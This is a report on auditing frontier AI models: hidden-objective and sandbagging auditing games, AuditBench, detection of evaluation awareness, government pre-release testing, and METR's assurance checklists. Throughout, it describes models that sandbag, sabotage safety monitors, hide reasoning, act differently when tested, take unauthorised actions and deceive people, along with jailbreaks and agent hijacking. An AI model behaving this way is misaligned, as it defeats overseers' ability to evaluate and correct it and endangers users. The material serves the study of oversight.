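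The training data probably helped most, because a team that noticed the chocolate could search the data for it and find a document explaining that reward models favor chocolate. Work on the model's internals also benefited, since the autoencoder in the original game had been trained on such documents, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out. A real developer's training data would rarely include a description of the model's hidden objective, so the game may make data access look more useful than it usually is.

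The experiment also had only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, such as bad luck or less skill, that team would still have been the API team one time in four. And because the API team lacked both the weights and the data, we can't tell from its failure which of the two mattered. The experiment shows that auditors can find a hidden objective when they have enough access, but it is weak evidence that they need that access.

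Researchers can't rerun the game with the same people, who now know the answer. Anthropic had AI agents play instead, since each new run starts with no memory of the last. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were both key to winning, which supports the original result. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may win less often on other models.

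### How many queries a tester needs

Black-box methods did produce some clues. Marks and colleagues found two techniques for getting the model to write in a role other than the assistant's, for example by having it continue a text about the assistant in the third person. One technique revealed information about reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples and the other in 1.2%.

Whether a tester would notice such clues depends on the number of samples. Suppose a query reveals the problem with probability p, and that the queries are independent. One query reveals nothing with probability 1 − p, and n queries in a row reveal nothing with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester therefore sees the problem at least once with probability

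1 − (1 − p)^n.

The technique that worked 11.4% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one clue in 25 samples. The weaker one needs about 250 samples for the same chance, which is still practical. In the public copy, however, Sheshadri and colleagues found that both techniques yielded almost nothing once they trained the model to resist questioning.

Rare failures take many more queries to find. If a model fails once in 100,000 queries, a tester who sends 10,000 queries has only a 1 − 0.99999^10,000 = 9.5% chance of seeing a failure. To raise that chance to 95%, the tester needs (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of queries. This gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is very close to 3/p for small p, so the tester needs about 300,000 queries. A failure this rare can still matter. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in early 2025 had sent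 one query a week, such a model would have failed about 5,000 times a week.

Output probabilities can save a tester a lot of work if the tester knows which output to look for. Suppose a dangerous answer is five tokens long, and the model gives each token a probability of 10% given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. A tester who can submit the answer and see the model's probabilities can calculate this by multiplying five numbers. But the result applies only to that wording and the prompt the tester chose, and the model could give the same advice in many other words.

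The choice of prompts is the more serious limitation, because p is an average over the prompts the tester uses. If a share q of those prompts meets the condition that triggers the failure, and the model then fails with probability r, then p = q × r. If none of the prompts meets the condition, q = 0 and the formula gives 1 − 1^n = 0, however large n is and however often the model misbehaves in real use.

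Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor could send it many ordinary prompts without discovering this. It helped to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to try next.

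### The argument over black-box audits

A year before the experiment, Casper and colleagues had made the general point that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. They also made five specific criticisms of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied to each in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe.

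| Casper and colleagues' criticism | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Testers can't try every input, so they rely on rules of thumb and miss unusual failures such as backdoors | Auditors can use all the historical data on how a system treated actual people, and don't need to understand the system |
| Testers can't study parts separately, such as a model without its output filter | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
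| A system can pass tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the tests can tune the system to pass them | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Black-box explanations of a decision are often wrong, including a language model's own account of its reasoning | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should look for harm instead |
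| Testers learn little about how to fix what they find | Fixing problems is an engineer's job, and an auditor who was paid for it would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil replied only to these criticisms and skipped the other half of the argument, about what deeper access adds. White-box access makes attacks stronger. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to calculate them on an open model, then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor with white-box access to the closed models could have used those models' own gradients. Deeper access also allows fine-tuning, which can bring out harmful abilities that a developer's safety training has only suppressed.

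White-box access may also let auditors show that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this, but it might do so in the next one. A white-box tester can check whether a classifier can predict from the model's activations if the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than example conversations, although it depends on the classifier being good enough to find the information if it is there.

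Casper and colleagues put as much weight on what they call outside-the-box access, meaning documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. An auditor who learns that the human raters came from an unrepresentative group knows which biases to look for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues suggest much the same safeguards against leaks as Charnock and colleagues later did. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities, as a precedent for on-site work.

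O'Neil is right about audits of systems that make the same kind of decision about many people, such as who gets a job interview or extra medical care. The harm there is usually a difference between averages, which doesn't take many cases to detect. Suppose an algorithm rejects 10% of qualified applicants from one group and 5% from another. With records of 1,000 qualified applicants from each group, the gap is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An auditor can detect this gap without examining how the algorithm works internally.

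But O'Neil's audits use more than black-box access. The historical data comes from the company that uses the algorithm, sometimes because a regulator insists on it. A researcher with $1,000 of API credits gets no comparable data. Casper and colleagues would count at least some of the company's data as outside-the-box access.

Casper and colleagues are right about general-purpose models before release. There is no record of how such a model has treated people, users can ask it anything, and a single rare failure could be very serious. O'Neil's claim that the reasoning doesn't matter also depends on a system behaving the same way after it passes its tests. That is reasonable to expect of a hiring algorithm, which can't detect when it is being audited, but risky to assume of a model that can.

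### The same comparison on 56 models

If Casper and colleagues are right, auditors who can look inside a model should find more. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditing tools on many models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four models with each behaviour, using different training methods, and trained all 56 not to confess.

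An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always use ordinary chat with the model. At the end of each investigation it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Black-box tools that the agent had to operate alone | 34.5–35.0% |
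| The same black-box tools, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| White-box: changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box ones. Among the models trained on documents, white-box tools helped somewhat on those that were easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools.

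The tools often found evidence that the agent failed to use. In one case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool did more damage because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

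Access to the model's internals sometimes helped. One model criticised AI regulation when a user brought up particular laws. On one version of this model, the agent discovered the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with the autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance. But with either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

These results count against the idea that white-box tools are already better, but they don't show that an ordinary API is enough. The best black-box tools worked by writing the start of the model's answer, or by giving it raw text without the usual division between user and assistant. Many commercial interfaces don't allow either. The agent also couldn't search training data, so AuditBench didn't test the resource that probably mattered most in Anthropic's game. A more capable investigator might also make better use of the model's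 internals.

However, the white-box tools may have had an unfair advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model to have one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces in its activations. A problem that develops gradually during normal training could be harder to detect.

Black-box testing works much better when a model doesn't hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to avoid detection. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models and got all five right.

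The automated tester's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, in which the models stated their intention, but the average scores hid this evidence. In one conversation, a saboteur's supposed fix for a crashing safety monitor left it checking for nothing. An outsider who received only average scores, as readers of a system card often do, would probably have cleared two of the saboteurs.

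### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods work less well if the model recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They showed each transcript to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the requester seemed to need the answer or just wanted to see how the model would respond. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

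The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting ties as half. A model that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

Li and colleagues found that every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini, so the choice of transcripts can change the ranking. They partly corrected for this. They also asked the models directly, which shows that models can recognise tests when prompted, but not how often they do so on their own or whether they then act differently.

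Other research gives some evidence on both points. Li and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being under evaluation in up to a third of some test runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Several teams have also changed the activations associated with recognising a test and found that this changed the model's safety-related behaviour. Outsiders with black-box access could not have produced this causal evidence.

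Counting remarks gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Monitoring also seems to be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

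Experts disagree about what this means for existing tests. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 people from companies, government, nonprofits and universities. They disagreed about whether a model's good behaviour in a scenario designed to tempt it means anything. Misbehaviour in such a scenario is a reason for concern, unless the model thought nothing was at stake. Good behaviour is harder to interpret if the model may have recognised the test.

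Testers may need the developer's help to make their scenarios more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The average score on their measure of how much a test resembles real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, so the less realistic tests apparently weren't misleading in this case, but an outsider without those materials couldn't have checked this.

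### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also hide what it is able to do, which researchers call sandbagging. This would undermine tests for dangerous capabilities, because a model that deliberately failed a biology test might be released with weaker safeguards. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found that models could sandbag when told to but had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

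UK AISI ran an auditing game to see whether testers would notice that a model had been trained to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models. The team trained two to underperform, one on many tasks and the other only on hacking puzzles. It did not train the other three to underperform, although some had harmless quirks intended to confuse the auditors. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models had been trained to underperform.

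In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try any prompts and examine activations, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They thought each of the three honest models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and they were "confident" that the only model fit for use was one that in fact underperformed on many tasks.

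In the second round, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They got two out of five right, still slightly worse than tossing a coin. They caught the sandbagger they had previously recommended and cleared one of the honest models, but they became less suspicious of the other sandbagger and got it wrong.

The result looks better if the goal is to measure a model's real ability. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though the researchers established this for the second model only after the game, because the auditors had run out of time. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

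For a safety test, it may be enough to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers run this kind of training before every important test. Outsiders could also do it through a fine-tuning API, but they would need permission to train on dangerous subjects and at least one correct answer to train on. A correct answer is easy to get for a maths problem but much harder for a task that no human has solved.

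White-box access alone was not enough for the auditors to succeed. They had probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, but they also flagged harmless quirks. The auditors couldn't tell which flags to believe, so they mostly ignored them. They would have done somewhat better if they had trusted the probes more, but had no good way to know that at the time.

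This was one game with one team, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate. The researchers had also directly trained for underperformance, as a dishonest developer might. A model that underperformed for its own reasons could be easier to catch, because its plan might appear in its chain of thought, or harder, if it resisted the extra training.

### Which failures the auditors found

The experiments mainly concern two of the eight kinds of failure, one of which is behaviour that stays hidden because it appears only in rare conditions or because the model recognises a test. Teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective that Anthropic had hidden in a model, while the team with only an API missed it. AuditBench shows that clever prompting can also find much hidden behaviour, but even the best tool failed in 42% of runs.

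The other is an undetected dangerous capability. In UK AISI's game, auditors using black-box and white-box tools mistook a strong model for a weak one, and fine-tuning corrected the mistake. None of the tasks was especially dangerous, so we don't yet know how well fine-tuning would work on tasks such as weapons research.

An auditor at a real company would have to confirm that the tested model was the one the public would get, because even complete access to the wrong version would not help. This question did not arise in these games because the researchers supplied the models themselves. The games also began with finished models, so they could not show whether an auditor would catch a failure during training or internal deployment.

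The games did not involve false claims, omitted tests or poor company practice. To find these problems, an auditor would need to compare the results with what the company had published, or see its internal documents, as Casper and colleagues proposed. O'Neil's method is better for finding harm from real use, because it starts from records of what happened to people.

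## Testing before release by the UK and US government institutes

In UK AISI's sandbagging game, the auditors investigated models that their colleagues had prepared. The institute also tests unreleased models from the leading AI companies, as does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both were originally called AI Safety Institutes. The British one became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The American one dates from a 2023 executive order under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce.

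Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with the companies.

### Two joint tests in late 2024

In late 2024 the institutes published detailed results from their joint tests of two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested both on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tried to get past Sonnet's safeguards.

In their full report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how they tried not to underestimate the model. Staff first ran each test on some practice tasks, looked for anything holding the model back, and adjusted their prompts and software before running the full set of tasks. On many tasks the model worked as an agent. It wrote a command, the testers' software ran it on an isolated computer, and the model read the output before writing the next command.

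The US testers gave o1 ten attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). This scoring is sensible because a real attacker can also keep trying. o1 solved 45% of the challenges by this measure, compared with 35% in an average single attempt.

The table combines the full o1 report with two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

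| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

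Some of these gaps are too small to mean anything. On the American hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few tasks, the standard error of Sonnet's score is about seven percentage points (√(0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.074). o1 solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that none of the others solved, which is better evidence of a real difference.

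The scores also depend heavily on the testers. In the November report, no model scored above 36% on the UK's apprentice-level challenges. The December report compared o1 with the same four models, the best of which scored 46%. The models hadn't changed, so UK AISI had probably found a better way to run them or given them more attempts. Anyone relying on the November figures would have underestimated models that were already on the market.

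NIST's summary and full report give different apprentice-level scores for o1. The summary gives 36%, ten points below the best comparison model, while the full report gives 46% for both models. Sonnet had scored 36% a month earlier, so someone may have copied that figure into the summary by mistake.

In biology, US AISI used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without extra tools, Sonnet scored well below PhD-level experts in every category except reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI ran its own biology tests on Sonnet but published no biology findings for Sonnet or o1.

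US AISI tested Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) that anyone could find online, and most of them worked. UK AISI also routinely got past the safeguards. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on October 22, but the public did not see them until November 19. NIST pointed out that other models were just as vulnerable and that a company may have further defences against misuse.

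The institutes said only that their access lasted "a limited period", and they expected users to discover better techniques later. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether either model was safe or appropriate to release. The version of o1 they tested lacked some safeguards planned for the public version and had trouble using tools. The testers worked around the tool problems but said a better-optimised version might score higher.

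OpenAI mentioned in o1's system card that the institutes had evaluated a version of the model, but left out the results. The institutes published the results on December 18, almost two weeks after the model's release.

### What deeper access found in 2025

By 2025 the institutes had moved from one-off tests to longer collaborations, which OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about on September 12. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for a user. CAISI found two security flaws in it but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they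 had logged in.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early, which helped it understand the design, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. Some customers were therefore using ChatGPT Agent before the flaws were fixed.

UK AISI focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its work began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, unfinished versions of its safeguards and its internal policy on biology. It also let them switch off individual protections and read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for dangerous content.

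A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning can see why an attack failed. Otherwise, the tester knows only that something blocked the request and has to guess what to change. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining its filters. UK AISI then tested again.

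Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to the filters that protect Claude. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received helpful-only models, early versions of the filters, descriptions of known weaknesses and the filters' numerical scores. Suppose a filter blocks any request that scores above 0.5. If a tester's first attempt scores 0.98 and the second 0.70, the filter blocks both, but the tester can see that the second came closer to getting through.

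The government testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. Anthropic responded to most of these with specific repairs. One attack worked against a wide range of requests and exposed a weakness in the design of the safeguards, so Anthropic restructured them instead of blocking that one attack.

Both companies chose which findings to describe, and neither discussed any weakness that it had decided to leave unfixed. NIST (2025) gave their accounts some independent support, saying that the posts described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work. OpenAI also reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that, towards the end, defeating them took sophisticated techniques.

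The testers would have found less without this help. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would be much harder for a malicious user to find, partly because it had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI's success rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from ordinary attackers, but testing with this help is a good way to find weaknesses before a patient attacker does.

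Evaluators have spent months on some models, but they had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

### More testing in 2026, but few published results

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on advanced models that companies still had not released. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government can take part.

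The public has seen few of the results. CAISI has published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, but a foreign company's model is a less sensitive subject than an unreleased American one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests since November 2023 and combines results from many models. It reports, for example, that models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Combined results help readers judge how fast AI is improving, but not whether a company should have released a particular model. The institute's reports from December 2026 on the difficulty of monitoring AI also focus on trends.

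In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that made the government's early access to AI models more formal. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) attributes the order to concern about Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had held back because it could expose weaknesses in critical computer systems. A draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Companies wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30.

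The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then offer the government access for up to 30 days before they give the model to other trusted partners. That maximum is about 21 weekdays, close to the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

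The order does not make any of this compulsory. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that it explicitly does not authorise a mandatory system of licences or advance clearance. The White House completed the detailed framework in August. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), the framework tests models' hacking abilities. This is a much narrower subject than the institutes covered in 2024.

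A month later, on September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

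### British testers lose early access

The second of those questions had become urgent in September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Some people in Britain feared that the most advanced models would soon be reviewed only in Washington (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

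UK AISI had good reason to want access to the new model. It had recently reported on how several AI agents behaved in hacking tests, most notably Anthropic's previous model, Mythos 5. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it.

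That person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so customers would not normally encounter these conditions. But the episode shows that testing can be dangerous. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls.

The problem appeared in about 8% of runs. If the runs were independent, a team with time for only ten runs would have had a 43% chance of missing it (0.918^10).

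The reason for Britain's exclusion became clearer in late September. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this. The request reportedly also applied to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had released these models on September 22, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official said the US made the request "because they're American companies" and applied this policy to every new frontier model.

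The administration soon changed its mind. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American companies could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented. If the report is right, UK AISI was shut out for only about a month, but in that time missed the chance to test several important models before release.

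### What governments add, and what they cannot guarantee

Governments have knowledge that private evaluators mostly lack. When the institutes tested o1, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the hacking tests and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. In a classified setting, staff can also compare a model's answer with information that a nonprofit like SecureBio would not be allowed to see.

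The institutes can also work with a company for years. UK AISI was in roughly weekly contact with OpenAI during the biology work, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the government testers at critical times. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so neither needs a company's money to test its model, but both need its cooperation. A tester who publishes something embarrassing might worry about losing access to the next model, though there is no evidence that this has influenced either institute's findings.

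Anthropic's redesigned filters are the best example of the benefit of this testing. Government testers found a general weakness, and Anthropic had enough information and time to correct it. The drawback showed most clearly in September, when UK AISI lost access because of a decision in Washington, even though it had the staff, the experience and a recent finding to follow up.

CAISI is exposed to politics too. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as its director after four days. The institute kept testing models and signed more agreements under the Trump administration, which people had expected to turn it from safety towards speeding up AI development. A change of government therefore does not necessarily end the work. But the renegotiated agreements are meant to reflect the administration's priorities, and the public can't compare them with the old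 ones.

Some secrecy is justified to avoid helping attackers and to protect unreleased products, but those reasons don't explain why the White House kept the whole testing framework secret. An outsider doesn't need to see hazardous questions to know how many days the testers had, which subjects they covered and whether the company fixed what they found.

It is also hard to tell whether test results ever change a release. The 2024 tests showed that Sonnet's safeguards were easy to defeat, and Anthropic still released the model. This may have been reasonable if the model's abilities were limited, but the institutes did not give an opinion. In 2025 the companies changed their safeguards in response to the institutes' findings, but neither reported delaying a release because of them.

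By mid-2026, the US government had much more influence over releases. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a government review. The results of that review are secret, so we don't know whether the government had found a specific danger or wanted American organisations to have the model first.

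### Three bills that would make access compulsory

Members of Congress have proposed replacing these voluntary arrangements with legal duties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep SB 53.

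| Proposal | How it would change the government's position |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A company would need approval before it released an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

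Under the MONITOR Act, a company could still refuse to cooperate, but it would presumably not get approval to release its model. This would give officials strong leverage before a release, but it might give them less over models that a company uses only internally, depending on how the law defined a release.

The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem more directly, because evaluators inside a company could see more than the finished product. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months, which is a long time given how often companies release new models.

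The revised FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a dangerous model without first setting federal standards that every model must meet. They could respond to new dangers without waiting for new rules. But it would be harder for companies to predict what the government would object to, and for outsiders to judge whether officials had been consistent.

Compulsory access would stop companies from refusing access or offering only a few days of it. It would not remove political influence, because all three bills put the regulator in the same department as CAISI. Political influence would matter more if the regulator could block releases, since officials could misuse that power to punish a company or overlook a danger. Supporters of the bills also need to win over President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, although his position appeared to be shifting,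 according to The Straits Times.

### The failures that government testers found

Government testing was best at finding weaknesses that the companies' own tests had missed, such as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the disguised requests that got past Anthropic's filters. With helpful-only models, the institutes were also less likely to miss a dangerous capability. They publish so little that we can't tell how often they still miss one, but the jump in hacking scores between the two 2024 reports suggests that they can.

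UK AISI found rare misbehaviour by Mythos 5 over a long series of runs, which a shorter test could easily have missed. Even in a long series, a model could hide such behaviour if it recognised that it was being tested. The institutes also acknowledged that they tested a different version of o1 from the one OpenAI released, but they could not show in their report how much the difference mattered.

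CAISI has tested models that never reached the public, so it could in principle learn about dangers that arise during internal deployment. But access to an unreleased model does not show how a company uses it, and neither institute has published a finding about such dangers. Their published tests also do not examine whether managers ignore warnings. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent found flaws that could have harmed real users, but neither institute's published work tracks harm from everyday use of models. The institutes could check many of the companies' published claims against their own results, but when they keep those results secret, a false or selective claim can go uncorrected in public.

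## METR's Frontier Risk Report: internal models and confidential information

In early 2026, METR assessed the dangers of four companies' use of unreleased models in their own work, which the government institutes' published tests don't cover. It tested the companies' best internal models and asked confidential questions about how staff used and supervised them. METR had tried parts of this method in two smaller projects the year before.

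### What OpenAI attested about GPT-5

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, looking for signs that the model could automate AI research or operate beyond human control. It used an AI monitor to read the model's chain of thought. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this monitoring helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it caught the model cheating many times.

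Such a check is of little use if the reasoning is misleading. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to write innocent-looking reasoning, METR might not have been able to tell from the transcripts. METR therefore asked OpenAI to attest, in an "assurance checklist", to facts that METR couldn't check. The answers made METR more confident in its results.

The public report on GPT-5 left out some of the checklist's details and wording. Sato, a METR employee, said it also left out some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and that none of the omissions affected the conclusions. METR later published a similar checklist that it had sent to Anthropic. The table lists some of that checklist's assumptions and why they would matter to an evaluator.

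| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The developer did not train the chain of thought to look acceptable, or penalise it for mentioning deception | The model could have harmful intentions and not write them down |
| The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible tokens | It could work out a plan that never appears in the text |
| Nobody saw the model sandbag at any point in training, and the developer was monitoring for this | METR could mistake a strong model for a weak one |
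| METR's access is good enough to match the best performance the developer has seen | Scores could be too low even if the model tried its best |
| No undisclosed tools or settings unlock further abilities | Employees could be using a more capable system than the one METR tested |

METR concluded that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create either danger. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR judged it a low-risk improvement of this kind, with no critical changes to its architecture or training incentives, neither of which an evaluator can learn about from a model's answers.

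### A wrong answer about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic completed its checklist as part of a different kind of project. It had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean that a model might act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, for example by poisoning a future model's training data. It made three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

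METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the non-public material METR saw, which included the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team at Anthropic, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. METR could also ask Anthropic staff questions.

In one of its checklist answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This finding weakened the evidence for the second claim, because a model that loses points for revealing bad intentions may learn to hide them. A reader of the original report would have had no reason to question the answer, and Anthropic itself doesn't seem to have known it was wrong.

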